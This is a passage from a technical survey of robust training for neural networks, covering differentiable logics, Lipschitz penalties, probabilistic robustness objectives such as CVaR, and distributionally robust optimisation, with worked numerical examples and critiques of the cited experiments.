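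Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, use a parameter p to adjust the compromise between idempotence and shadow-lifting. They use truth values from 0 to infinity and define "a and b" as (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p). For a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, this gives 0.31 at p = 1 and 0.50 at p = 10, which is close to the minimum of a and b. "A and A" is half of A at p = 1 and 93% of A at p = 10. The rule is associative and shadow-lifting at every finite p. It becomes idempotent only in the limit as p goes to infinity, where it is no longer shadow-lifting.

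Capucci and colleagues also criticise the main theorem behind DL2, that the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. A training loss almost never reaches zero, and the theorem gives no meaning to nonzero values. An average DL2 penalty of 0.001, for example, could mean that every input exceeds its bound by 0.001, or that 1% of inputs exceed it by 0.1. They prove that in their logic every value of the loss corresponds to a degree of satisfaction. The proof covers only formulas without "for every", so it does not yet apply to robustness over a whole ball.

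### Training for one property and checking another

Casadio and colleagues define three measures of how well a network satisfies a property:

- *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of inputs for which a verifier proves the property throughout the ball.
- *Constraint security* is the share for which an attack finds no violation.
- *Constraint accuracy* is the share of randomly chosen points in the balls at which the property holds.

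Constraint satisfaction can never exceed constraint security or constraint accuracy, just as certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack. Constraint accuracy turned out to be uninformative. It was 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, random draws rarely hit the points that violate the constraint. Fischer and colleagues use "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and colleagues call constraint security.

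For the main comparison, Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with 30 hidden neurons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and on photographs of German traffic signs. They trained the baseline with cross-entropy alone and the other networks with an added DL2 penalty for one of the properties, with ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10. They then used the verifier Marabou to check three properties on 200 test images from each collection. The table shows the percentage of constraint satisfaction for two of these properties, first for clothing and then for traffic signs.

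| Property checked | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | **34.0 / 4.5** |
| Standard, δ = 10 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | **100.0 / 97.0** |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps a network satisfy a weaker one. Their Lipschitz network did far better on standard robustness than the network trained for it, but the two training losses differed in strictness. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz penalty allowed an output change of at most 1 anywhere in the ball, while the standard-robustness penalty allowed 10. The Lipschitz network therefore trained with a tenfold safety margin on the property that Marabou checked. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 might have done just as well, so the experiment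 can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of a tighter limit.

The weak result for strong classification robustness may also come from the setup. Marabou can't handle the function that turns scores into probabilities, so the networks returned raw scores between −100 and 100. If the penalty used these scores, η = 0.52 would only require the correct class to score above 0.52. Another class could still score 5, so the proof that the strong property implies the plain one would not apply.

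The third property was Lipschitz robustness with L = 10. No network satisfied it on any image, not even the networks trained for it. A single steep spot anywhere in the ball violates this property, however small the resulting output change.

The Lipschitz penalty had little effect on standard accuracy. In models with 100 hidden neurons, standard accuracy on clothing was 88.2% for the baseline, 86.6% with the Lipschitz penalty and 85.1% with adversarial training. On traffic signs, the figures were 92.4%, 93.1% and 83.5%. Adversarial training defended best overall against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, followed by the Lipschitz penalty.

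### Handwritten digits and a gliding drone

Some early results for DL2 look almost too good. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues required every image in the ball to keep a high probability for its class y. Constraint security rose from 0% to 99.95%, and standard accuracy stayed at 92.18%. If y is the true label and "high" means above one half, the 7.82% of images that the network misclassifies violate the property even unaltered, so at most 92.18% could satisfy it. So either the experiment used a looser requirement or the search missed many violations.

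Flinkow and colleagues tested standard robustness on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a large radius (ε = 0.3) and a strict limit on the output change (δ = 0.05):

| Training | Standard accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| DL2 penalty | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| Fuzzy penalty | 86.27% | 99.15% | 92.18% |

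The baseline passes most random tests but fails almost every attack. Both penalties fix this, though the fuzzy one lowers accuracy by 13 points and the DL2 one by only about 2. The formula contains a single comparison, so the rules for "and" and "or" are not used, and the two losses differ only in how they penalise a violation. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the balance between accuracy and the penalty, which was set by an automatic method. Flinkow and colleagues also chose the best of the last ten training epochs by its test scores, which slightly favours both penalties.

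Their framework also replaces the ball with a *hyper-rectangle*, which sets separate lower and upper limits for each input. This suits controllers, whose inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. They tested it on a simulated gliding drone that steers by shifting its centre of mass. The network receives six measurements and returns a position between 0.181 and 0.193. The table shows constraint security, followed by the root-mean-square error as a share of the output range. The baseline error is 3.0%.

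| Requirement | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path: pitch down | 34.4% | 98.4% / 5.5% | 98.4% / 5.7% |
| Near the path at a suitable angle: output between 0.184 and 0.19 | 0% | 95.3% / 8.6% | 82.8% / 9.0% |
| Just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 95.3% / 10.2% | 92.2% / 9.7% |
| Near the path: Lipschitz with L = 0.3 | 0% | 71.9% / 15.4% | 93.8% / 18.0% |

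The error rises with every requirement and is five to six times the baseline for the Lipschitz one. Every security figure is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each was measured on 64 test inputs. If so, a gap of three percentage points is a difference of only two inputs.

Only the second requirement has an "and" in its output condition, and Flinkow and colleagues tried four fuzzy logics on it. Three scored 82.8% and the fourth 85.9%. The four losses are identical for this requirement because an output cannot be both too low and too high. At least one half of the condition is always fully true, and every fuzzy "and" then returns the value of the other half. The small difference in scores must come from chance or the implementation.

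Constraint security does not prove that a network satisfies a constraint, and Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that such losses offer almost no formal guarantees. Capucci and colleagues cite an experimental comparison in which none of the most popular differentiable logics gave good results with verifiers such as Marabou. Similarly, the adversarially trained network discussed earlier resisted most attacks but was hard to verify. Flinkow and colleagues suggest adding ideas from certified training.

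### Lipschitz penalties at random neighbours

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses a version of the Lipschitz penalty that needs less computation. The model maps an image x to a short vector φ(x), its *embedding*, and chooses the class whose prototype, a typical example, has the closest embedding. If no embedding shift smaller than r can change the class, and the mapping stretches distances by at most a factor of L, then no image change smaller than r/L can change the class. For example, if r = 0.5 and L = 2, no image change smaller than 0.25 can change it.

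The penalty for each training image x is

max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² − L²‖x′ − x‖²)

where x′ is the image plus random noise. This needs only one extra network evaluation per image, far fewer than PGD.

A lower L does not automatically increase the safe radius. If training simply halves every distance in the embedding, L and r both halve, and r/L stays the same. In the experiments, L had little effect outside a narrow range. Values above about 0.7 left the penalty inactive, because ordinary training already kept the stretching below that level, and reducing L from 0.032 to 0 changed almost nothing. The weight of the penalty mattered more. The table shows how often the random neighbours violated the limit at L = 0.032, followed by standard accuracy:

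| Weight of the penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% / 98.5% | 100% / 78.1% | 98% / 76.4% |
| 10 | 25% / 98.3% | 95% / 75.5% | 55% / 66.5% |
| 100 | 4% / 98.1% | 40% / 67.0% | 13% / 30.7% |

Khan and colleagues chose a weight of 10, at which most CIFAR-10 neighbours still violate the limit, so r/L is not a guaranteed radius. Random neighbours also rarely point in the worst direction, the same weakness that made constraint accuracy uninformative.

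The penalty still helped on MNIST. With an l∞ radius of 0.2, the prototype model trained with it kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD, while the models trained without it fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not increase the average l2 change that a different attack needed to fool the prototype model. Khan and colleagues also report that in early experiments they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase, which misdirected the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was.

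## Objectives between the average and the worst perturbation

A model can withstand almost every random perturbation and still fail under almost every attack. A designer may care more about the random perturbations, because camera noise, for example, isn't chosen to cause errors, and requiring a model to withstand every perturbation usually reduces accuracy. Several objectives fall between the average and the worst case by drawing perturbations from a distribution and giving extra weight to the ones that cause high loss.

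Let δ be a random perturbation drawn from a distribution over the perturbation set, such as the uniform distribution over a ball. For a fixed example (x, y) and model f, the loss L = ℓ(f(x + δ), y) is then random. Adversarial training looks for the largest value of L. The objectives in this section replace that maximum with another summary of L, and training minimises the average of that summary over the data.

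### Four summaries of the losses around one input

The simplest summary is the mean, E[L]. Benjie Wang, Stefan Webb and Tom Rainforth proposed it in 2021 as the *statistically robust risk*. With the 0-1 loss, it is the probability that the model misclassifies a random example after a random perturbation. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the matching training method, which adds one random perturbation to each training image and otherwise trains as usual.

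The mean does not show how the failures are spread. Suppose model A misclassifies 10% of the perturbations of every image, while model B misclassifies every perturbation of 10% of the images and none of the others. Both have a risk of 10%. Four adjustable families can tell them apart:

- The **L^q norm** is (E[L^q])^(1/q), with q ≥ 1. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed it for measuring robustness between the two extremes.
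- The **log-mean-exponential** is (1/t) ln E[e^(tL)], with t > 0. A negative t would discount high losses instead.
- The **ρ-quantile** is the smallest number u that L exceeds with probability at most ρ. Robey and colleagues use it to define *probabilistically robust learning*.
- **CVaR**, the conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst fraction ρ of the losses. Papers disagree about whether its index is the size of this tail or the point where the tail begins. Here ρ is always the size.

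The ρ-quantile of the 0-1 loss is 1 if the model misclassifies more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations, and 0 otherwise. Model A fails on every image at ρ = 0.05 and on none at ρ = 0.2, while model B fails on 10% of images at both values.

The table applies the four families to the five losses from the earlier photograph example, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9, treated as equally likely:

| Family | Loosest shown | Second | Third | Strictest |
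|---|---|---|---|---|
| L^q norm | q = 1: 2 | q = 2: 4.05 | q = 10: 7.66 | q → ∞: 9 |
| Log-mean-exponential | t → 0: 2 | t = 0.5: 5.88 | t = 10: 8.84 | t → ∞: 9 |
| Quantile | ρ = 0.5: 0 | ρ = 0.3: 1 | ρ = 0.1: 9 | ρ = 0: 9 |
| CVaR | ρ = 1: 2 | ρ = 0.5: 4 | ρ = 0.3: 6.33 | ρ → 0: 9 |

Three of the families start at the mean loss over perturbations, which corresponds to training on noisy images rather than ordinary training. Unlike them, the quantile does not depend on how large the losses in the tail are. If the loss of 9 became 99, the quantile at ρ = 0.3 would still be 1, while CVaR would rise from 6.33 to 66.3.

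Robey and colleagues object that the L^q norm is hard to compute during training, that the gradient of the log-mean-exponential becomes unstable at large t, and that users can't tell from q or t how robust the model will be. The gradient weights each perturbation in proportion to e^(tL), so in the example the perturbation with a loss of 9 already gets 95% of the weight at t = 0.5. The objection about interpretation can be partly answered with a standard inequality. If the log-mean-exponential is V, then at most a fraction ρ of perturbations have a loss above V + ln(1/ρ)/t. For t = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3 this limit is 8.29, far above the actual quantile of 1.

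### Why the strict end is the essential supremum

As their parameters approach their strictest values, all four families approach the *essential supremum*, the smallest number that L exceeds with probability zero. None of them can exceed it. For any level u below it, L exceeds u with some probability π > 0, so the L^q norm is at least u · π^(1/q) and the log-mean-exponential is at least u + ln(π)/t. Both bounds approach u as q or t grows, however small π is.

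The ordinary supremum, which adversarial training is meant to minimize, can be higher than the essential supremum. If a classifier is wrong at a single point of the ball, an attacker can choose that point, but a uniform random draw hits it with probability zero. The two are equal when the loss is continuous and the distribution covers the whole ball, because a high loss at one point then implies high losses in a small region around it.

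That region may be far too small to matter in practice. Suppose the loss is M on a fraction 10^(−100) of the ball and zero elsewhere. The exact L^q norm is 79% of M at q = 1,000, but no feasible number of random draws would hit the region, so an estimate based on them would be zero.

### The CVaR formula and how to train on it

The quantile is awkward for gradient descent. With the 0-1 loss, it jumps from 0 to 1 as the share of misclassified perturbations passes ρ. Robey and colleagues therefore train on CVaR, which is never lower than the quantile and is its tightest convex upper bound. CVaR can be written as a minimisation over one extra number α:

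CVaR_ρ(L) = min over α of ( α + E[max(L − α, 0)] / ρ )

The formula follows in three steps:

1. Raising α slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(L > α)/ρ times that amount.
2. The sum therefore falls while more than a fraction ρ of the losses lie above α, and rises once fewer do. It is lowest when α is the ρ-quantile.
3. There, the second term is the average amount by which the worst fraction ρ of the losses exceed α. Adding α gives their average.

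In the example with ρ = 0.3, the quantile is 1. Only the loss of 9 exceeds it, by 8 with probability 0.2, so the formula gives 1 + (0.2 × 8)/0.3 ≈ 6.33. Averaging the worst 30% directly gives the same result, (0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 1)/0.3.

The training algorithm alternates between updating α and updating the network. For each image, it draws 20 random perturbations, computes their losses, and takes a gradient step on that image's α. The step raises α if more than a fraction ρ of the losses are at or above it, and lowers α otherwise. After several such steps, each with new random perturbations, the algorithm updates the network to reduce the average of max(L − α, 0)/ρ, so only perturbations with losses above α affect the network.

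The search for α is convex for any network, unlike the search for an attack. But 20 draws include on average only 0.2 from the worst 1%, so the method estimates the tail at ρ = 0.01 very poorly.

### Whether ρ = 1/2 gives the average

At ρ = 1/2, the quantile objective takes the median of the losses over perturbations, so it equals the average loss only if the losses have equal mean and median. Robey and colleagues write that it recovers the average if the perturbation distribution has equal mean and median, as uniform and Gaussian distributions do, but this condition is not sufficient. For example, if δ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is δ², the mean loss is 1/3 but the median is 1/4. With the 0-1 loss, a model that misclassifies 30% of perturbations has a mean loss of 0.3 and a median of 0.

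The claim does hold when the loss is linear in δ. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the quantile does not approach the average for general distributions, but consider this unimportant because users will want a ρ near zero. CVaR equals the average at ρ = 1.

The earlier example of a medical test shows what ρ = 1/2 recovers instead. Sick patients, 10% of the total, have scores centred on +2, and healthy patients have scores centred on −2. Suppose a random shift, uniform between −1 and 1, replaces the attacker. If a sick patient's score is a distance s above the threshold, with s at most 1, the shift pushes it below with probability (1 − s)/2, which exceeds ρ when s < 1 − 2ρ.

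Ignoring a fraction ρ of the shifts is therefore the same as facing a worst-case attacker with a radius of 1 − 2ρ. The earlier formula for the best threshold, ln 9/(2m), applies with m = 2 − (1 − 2ρ). For ρ = 0.1 this gives m = 1.2 and a threshold of 0.92.

| ρ | Equivalent worst-case radius | Best threshold | Error on unaltered scores | Probabilistic error at this ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.22% | 1.22% |
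| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.31% | 3.37% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.55% | 5.43% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.87% | 6.85% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.92% | 7.01% |

In this case, the best threshold at ρ = 1/2 is 0.55, the same as in ordinary training, because more than half of the shifts cause an error exactly when the unaltered score is on the wrong side of the threshold. Training on noise, which minimises the average error over the shifts, gives a threshold of about 0.72.

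### Why the cost in accuracy vanishes in high dimension

When the input is a single score, allowing errors on 1% of the shifts barely changes the best threshold. Robey and colleagues prove that the result is very different for inputs with many dimensions, in a setting with two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier and perturbations drawn uniformly from an l2 ball of radius ε.

An attacker points the whole perturbation straight at the decision boundary. A random perturbation spreads over all d directions, so its part towards the boundary is roughly ε/√d times a standard normal variable. Ignoring the worst fraction ρ then leaves an effective radius of

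v ≈ ε · z/√d

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ, or 2.33 for ρ = 0.01.

This example uses the same class means and shares as before, with ε = 1 and d = 3,072, the number of dimensions in a small colour image. At ρ = 0.01, the effective radius is 0.042 and the best threshold is 0.56. The probabilistic error is 1.34%, compared with 1.22% without perturbations and 7.01% against an attacker. The gap between the probabilistic error and the ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but it doesn't shrink when ρ = 0.

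The loss of accuracy vanishes because the requirement becomes so easy to meet, although Robey and colleagues present this as an escape from the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The ordinary threshold of 0.55 also has a probabilistic error of 1.34%, so training for probabilistic robustness gains almost nothing here. ρ would have to be below 10^(−190) to keep the effective radius even half as large as the attacker's. The theorem covers linear classifiers, and deep networks can be more sensitive to noise, which leaves more room for improvement.

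### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and perturbed the images uniformly within an l∞ ball of radius 8/255. They counted an image as probabilistically robust at ρ = 0.01 if the network classified at least 99 of 100 random perturbations correctly.

| Training objective | Standard accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | Robust at ρ = 0.01 | Accuracy under PGD |
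|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **94.38%** | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Mean over noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Log-mean-exponential | 93.19% | 89.95% | 76.46% | 8.93% |
| L^q norm | 85.07% | 84.41% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| Quantile, through CVaR | 93.82% | **93.77%** | **88.55%** | 0.71% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | **47.07%** |

The quantile method keeps almost all the standard accuracy and is the most robust to random perturbations, but it misclassifies more than 99% of images under attack. The CVaR objective averages the loss over the worst of its random draws. Those draws seldom include the perturbations that an attack finds, which are the ones PGD training uses.

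The PGD network scores lower at ρ = 0.01 mainly because it misclassifies more unperturbed images. Its probabilistic score is 97.6% of its standard accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the quantile method. A test with 100 draws is also imprecise at this level, since an image with a true failure rate of 2% passes about 40% of the time.

It is unclear how much of the quantile method's lead comes from its focus on the tail. Robey and colleagues tuned ρ from 0.01 to 4 and found that larger values tended to give more probabilistic robustness. They suggest that training may be unstable at small ρ. For ρ above 1, the CVaR formula has no minimum, because lowering α always lowers the sum. Once α is below every sampled loss, the method weights all perturbations equally and so trains on the mean over noise. The best network may therefore have come from an objective much closer to the mean than to the worst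 1%.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, reran the method at four fixed settings, using the original code as a base. They measured all four networks at ρ = 0.01:

| ρ used in training | Standard accuracy | Robust at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.73% | 69.96% |
| 0.1 | 88.28% | 78.28% |
| 0.3 | 89.97% | 80.87% |
| 0.5 | 90.74% | 81.57% |

The network trained for the tested level did worst, and even the best network was 7 points below the original result. In principle, ρ is the share of perturbations on which the model may fail, but in these runs, setting it to the desired share was a poor way to get that robustness.

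### Misclassified points that cost nothing

Bungert and colleagues also found a flaw in the definition of the quantile loss. The loss depends only on the fraction of perturbations the model gets wrong, so it can be zero even when the model misclassifies the original input. Suppose inputs are single numbers, perturbations are uniform between −1 and 1, and a classifier is wrong only on an interval of width 0.1 around x. It misclassifies x but only 5% of the perturbations, so the loss at ρ = 0.1 is zero.

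Their repair takes the larger of the ordinary loss at x and the quantile loss. With the 0-1 loss, the resulting risk splits into two parts:

repaired risk = standard error + probabilistic boundary error

This is the earlier split of the worst-case error, except that a correctly classified input counts towards the second part only if the model misclassifies more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations. Bungert and colleagues interpret the second part as a measure of the length of the decision boundary.

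A best classifier may also fail to exist. Consider two inputs with different labels whose balls overlap. If ρ is slightly smaller than the share of each ball that lies in the overlap, a classifier can divide the overlap into stripes of the two classes and get zero loss on both inputs. As the stripes become ever finer, they approach an even mixture of the two classes, which doesn't assign a single label to each point. The striped classifiers are themselves optimal, so this example has a solution, but the usual way of proving that one exists in general fails because the limit of a sequence of classifiers may not be a classifier.

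Bungert and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier exists for CVaR instead. If the model misclassifies a fraction P of the perturbations, the CVaR of the 0-1 loss is min(P/ρ, 1), because the worst fraction ρ contains only errors when P is at least ρ, and all the errors otherwise. With P = 5% and ρ = 10%, the quantile loss is 0 and CVaR is 0.5. Their proof covers every penalty that rises with P and is concave, including this one. For the quantile loss, they prove existence only among soft classifiers, which return a number between 0 and 1.

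As ρ grows beyond 1, the repaired CVaR risk approaches the ordinary error, while the original approaches zero for every classifier. As ρ falls to zero, the lowest achievable risk of both versions approaches the lowest worst-case risk, provided that the perturbation distribution covers the ball. However, the classifiers that achieve the lowest CVaR risk may differ from those with the lowest worst-case risk unless the distribution meets a further condition.

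The repair made little difference in experiments. When trained with ρ = 0.5 and evaluated at ρ = 0.01, the repaired method reached 81.21% probabilistic robustness and the original reached 81.57%. Networks trained with either version misclassified some CIFAR-10 images but correctly classified most random perturbations of them, and the repair did not clearly reduce the number of such images. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to CVaR being calculated only approximately during training.

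### Learning from a finite sample

Robey and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness can also need fewer examples than worst-case robustness (ρ = 0). For any ρ₀ below 1/2, they construct a family of classifiers for which worst-case robustness needs a number of examples that grows with ln(1/ρ₀), while probabilistic robustness at any ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀ needs only as many as ordinary learning.

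Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that this advantage is not general. They measure the complexity of a family by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning succeeds whenever this number is finite. A *proper* learner must return a member of the family, as training a network of fixed design does. For every ρ, they construct a family with a VC dimension of at most 1 on which no proper learner succeeds under the quantile loss, even when perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball. The two results don't contradict each other because both concern specially built families.

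The difficulty is that the quantile loss jumps when P, the fraction of misclassified perturbations, passes ρ. The CVaR loss, min(P/ρ, 1), avoids this by rising gradually, with a slope of at most 1/ρ. Raman and colleagues prove that minimising such a loss on the training data works for every family of finite VC dimension. Their bound on the number of training examples needed grows roughly as 1/ρ².

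A second solution is to train at a stricter level than the one that matters. If a learner minimises the quantile loss at ρ = 0.01 on enough data, its risk at ρ = 0.05 will be close to or below the best achievable risk at 0.01. The same argument works when the learner minimises the worst-case loss, and the guarantee then holds for any perturbation distribution, including one the learner never saw. The guarantee is relative to the best worst-case risk in the family, so it is weak if that risk is high.

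### The choice of distribution and the comparison with adversarial training

Every objective in this section depends on the perturbation distribution the designer chose, which is why a guarantee for any distribution is valuable. "Correct on 99% of perturbations" means something different for uniform noise than for Gaussian noise, and neither may resemble the errors of a real sensor. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) provides a conservative risk estimate for evaluating models when the perturbation distribution is unknown.

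In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well training on one kind of noise carries over to others. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained on uniform noise of up to 8/255 and tested it at a larger radius of 0.1, counting only images that it classified correctly without noise. It was right on 82.3% of uniform perturbations, but on 67.4% of Gaussian perturbations and 66.3% of Laplace perturbations, which have heavier tails. A PGD-trained network scored between 94.3% and 96.6% on all three.

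The full benchmark covers 229 models on seven datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally produces better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods. Much of the apparent disagreement with Robey and colleagues' table comes from which images each paper counts.

Zhang and colleagues leave out images that a model misclassifies without noise, arguing that a wrong answer that survives noise is not robust. Robey and colleagues' measure gives no credit for such answers, because it requires the correct label. Leaving the images out favours less accurate models, because their ordinary mistakes no longer lower their scores. Multiplying the score by standard accuracy counts those mistakes as failures again. The table applies this correction to 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10.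 Its last accuracy column gives the average share of perturbations of up to 0.1 that a network classifies correctly, also counting images misclassified without noise as failures.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust at ρ = 0.01, of correct images | Robust at ρ = 0.01, of all images | Average under noise up to 0.1, all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **94.9%** | 89.8% | 85.2% | 58.5% | **3** |
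| Mean over uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | **89.4%** | 77.5% | **3** |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 70.7% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 81.0% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | **84.5%** | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | **98.2%** | 84.8% | 83.8% | 160 |

Like TRADES, KL-PGD finds altered images by maximising the change in the prediction. It then trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. AT-PR runs several PGD attacks on each image and trains on whichever resulting image is surrounded by the largest region of misclassified points.

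The PGD score on all images is 82.2%, close to the 82.3% that Robey and colleagues reported. At the training radius, simple noise training scores highest, slightly above their reported score for the quantile method. In their experiments, noise training did no better than ordinary training, which suggests that their noise-training baseline was weak. Adversarial training scores highest when the noise is larger than the perturbations used in training.

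CVaR also took twice as long to train as PGD in this benchmark, although Robey and colleagues describe it as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD alone can mislead, since the CVaR network kept 33.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD but none under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network kept 46.3% under AutoAttack.

Methods that train on random perturbations had smaller gaps between training and test performance. For probabilistic robustness at the training radius, the gap was 4.8 points with uniform noise and 11.4 with PGD. Training on the mean loss over random noise is therefore a strong choice if the designer expects only small disturbances of a known kind, and it takes very little compute. Adversarial training is the better choice for larger or unfamiliar noise.

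## Worst case over data distributions and groups

Adversarial training protects against changes to individual inputs. It does not address a change in which inputs are common, as when a hospital begins to see many more elderly patients. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) takes the worst case over whole data distributions instead:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

U is the ambiguity set, and E_Q is the average over data drawn from Q. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when they know only the mean and variance of demand.

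Distributions with the same mean and variance can be very different. A quantity that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1. So does one that equals 0 in 99% of cases and is otherwise +10 or −10 with equal probability. Later work therefore often uses a distance between distributions and defines U as every distribution within a radius r of a reference, normally the training data. Some distances only allow Q to change how much each example counts, while others also allow it to change the examples themselves.

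### Changing the weights of the examples

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 on four training examples. Ordinary training gives each example a weight of 1/4, for an average loss of 0.60. An adversary free to choose the weights would put all the weight on the last example, for a loss of 2.0. The ambiguity set limits which weights the adversary can choose.

One common limit is KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ r, where P is the reference distribution. By a duality theorem that Kuhn and colleagues prove for a wide class of divergences, the worst-case average for r > 0 equals the minimum over λ₀ and λ > 0 of

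λ₀ + λr + λ · E_P[e^((ℓ − λ₀)/λ) − 1]

This simplifies in three steps:

1. The slope in λ₀ is zero when E_P[e^((ℓ − λ₀)/λ)] = 1, which gives λ₀ = λ ln E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)].
2. At this λ₀ the last term is zero, leaving λ₀ + λr.
3. Writing t for 1/λ gives the worst-case average as the minimum over t > 0 of (1/t) ln E_P[e^(tℓ)] + r/t.

The first part is the log-mean-exponential again, now applied to the losses of different examples, and t is the *tilt parameter*. At t = 1, the four losses give ln 2.705, or about 1.00. The gradient weights are proportional to e^(tℓ), so the last example gets 68% of the weight and the others get 10%, 10% and 11%.

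These weights are also the worst distribution within a KL radius of 0.41. The average loss under them is 1.41, and subtracting r/t = 0.41 gives the tilted loss of 1.00.

A designer can fix either r or t, and the choice affects how the weights change during training. If all four losses halve, the last example keeps 68% of the weight under a fixed r, and the matching t doubles to 2. With t fixed at 1, that weight falls to 46%. Training with a fixed t therefore moves towards ordinary training as the losses shrink.

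CVaR, written in the previous section as a minimisation over one extra number, is also the worst-case weighted loss when the weights are capped. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) gives this form, in which no example's weight may exceed 1/ρ times its ordinary weight. With ρ = 1/2, the cap for the four examples is 1/2, so the adversary splits the weight between the two highest losses and gets a weighted loss of 1.10. With ρ = 1/4, the cap is 1, so the adversary can put all the weight on the last example.

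A third limit uses the *chi-squared divergence*, the average under P of (q/p − 1)², where q/p is the factor by which Q changes an example's weight. Since these factors average 1,

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = E_P[(q/p − 1)(ℓ − mean)] ≤ √r · (standard deviation of ℓ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product, so the worst-case average is at most the mean plus √r standard deviations. Kuhn and colleagues note that researchers usually call this variance regularisation, although the added term is a standard deviation.

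The bound is exact if the factors that would attain it, 1 + √r(ℓ − mean)/(standard deviation), are all nonnegative. The four losses have a standard deviation of 0.81. With r = 1, the factors are positive, the last example gets 68% of the weight, and the worst-case average is 1.41, nearly the same as in the KL example. With r = 4, the formula gives 2.22, which exceeds the largest loss because the two easiest examples get negative weights. A model trained to minimize the formula could lower its value by increasing the loss on those two examples. DRO avoids this because its weights are never negative.

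DRO also remains convex in the model's parameters if the original loss is convex, whereas minimising a mean plus a variance can be NP-hard even with a convex loss.

Kuhn and colleagues show that other smooth divergences give nearly the same objective when the radius r is small. With KL, for example, the added term is about √(2r) standard deviations of the loss. The result requires a bounded loss, but a weaker condition is enough for divergences that penalise large weights heavily enough.

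### What each distance penalises

Gotoh and colleagues calculate how quickly the worst-case average loss rises as the ambiguity set starts to grow, and show that this rate is always a measure of the spread of the losses. For KL and chi-squared divergence, the rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. For *total variation*, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, it is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest loss.

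For CVaR with ρ just below 1, the rate is the mean minus the lowest loss, because a weight cap slightly above normal lets the adversary do little more than drop the easiest examples and spread their weight over the rest. To penalise the upper tail directly, a designer can mix the ordinary mean with a small share of CVaR at a fixed ρ, which makes the rate CVaR minus the mean.

The choice can reverse a comparison between models. Let model A have the four losses above and model B have losses of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8:

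| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.81 | **0.35** |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.9 | **0.656** | 0.667 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.5 | 1.10 | **0.80** |

Model A is slightly more robust at ρ = 0.9 and much less robust at ρ = 0.5. Gotoh and colleagues warn that a DRO solution can be more fragile than the ordinary solution under a different ambiguity set. They recommend choosing the set based on which part of the loss distribution the designer needs to control.

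### Known groups

In *group DRO*, the designer divides the data into groups, such as patients scanned on different machines, and minimises the largest average loss of any group:

min over θ of max over groups g of E[ℓ | g]

The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the group distributions. The average loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group. The adversary can change each group's share of the data but not the relative weights of examples within a group.

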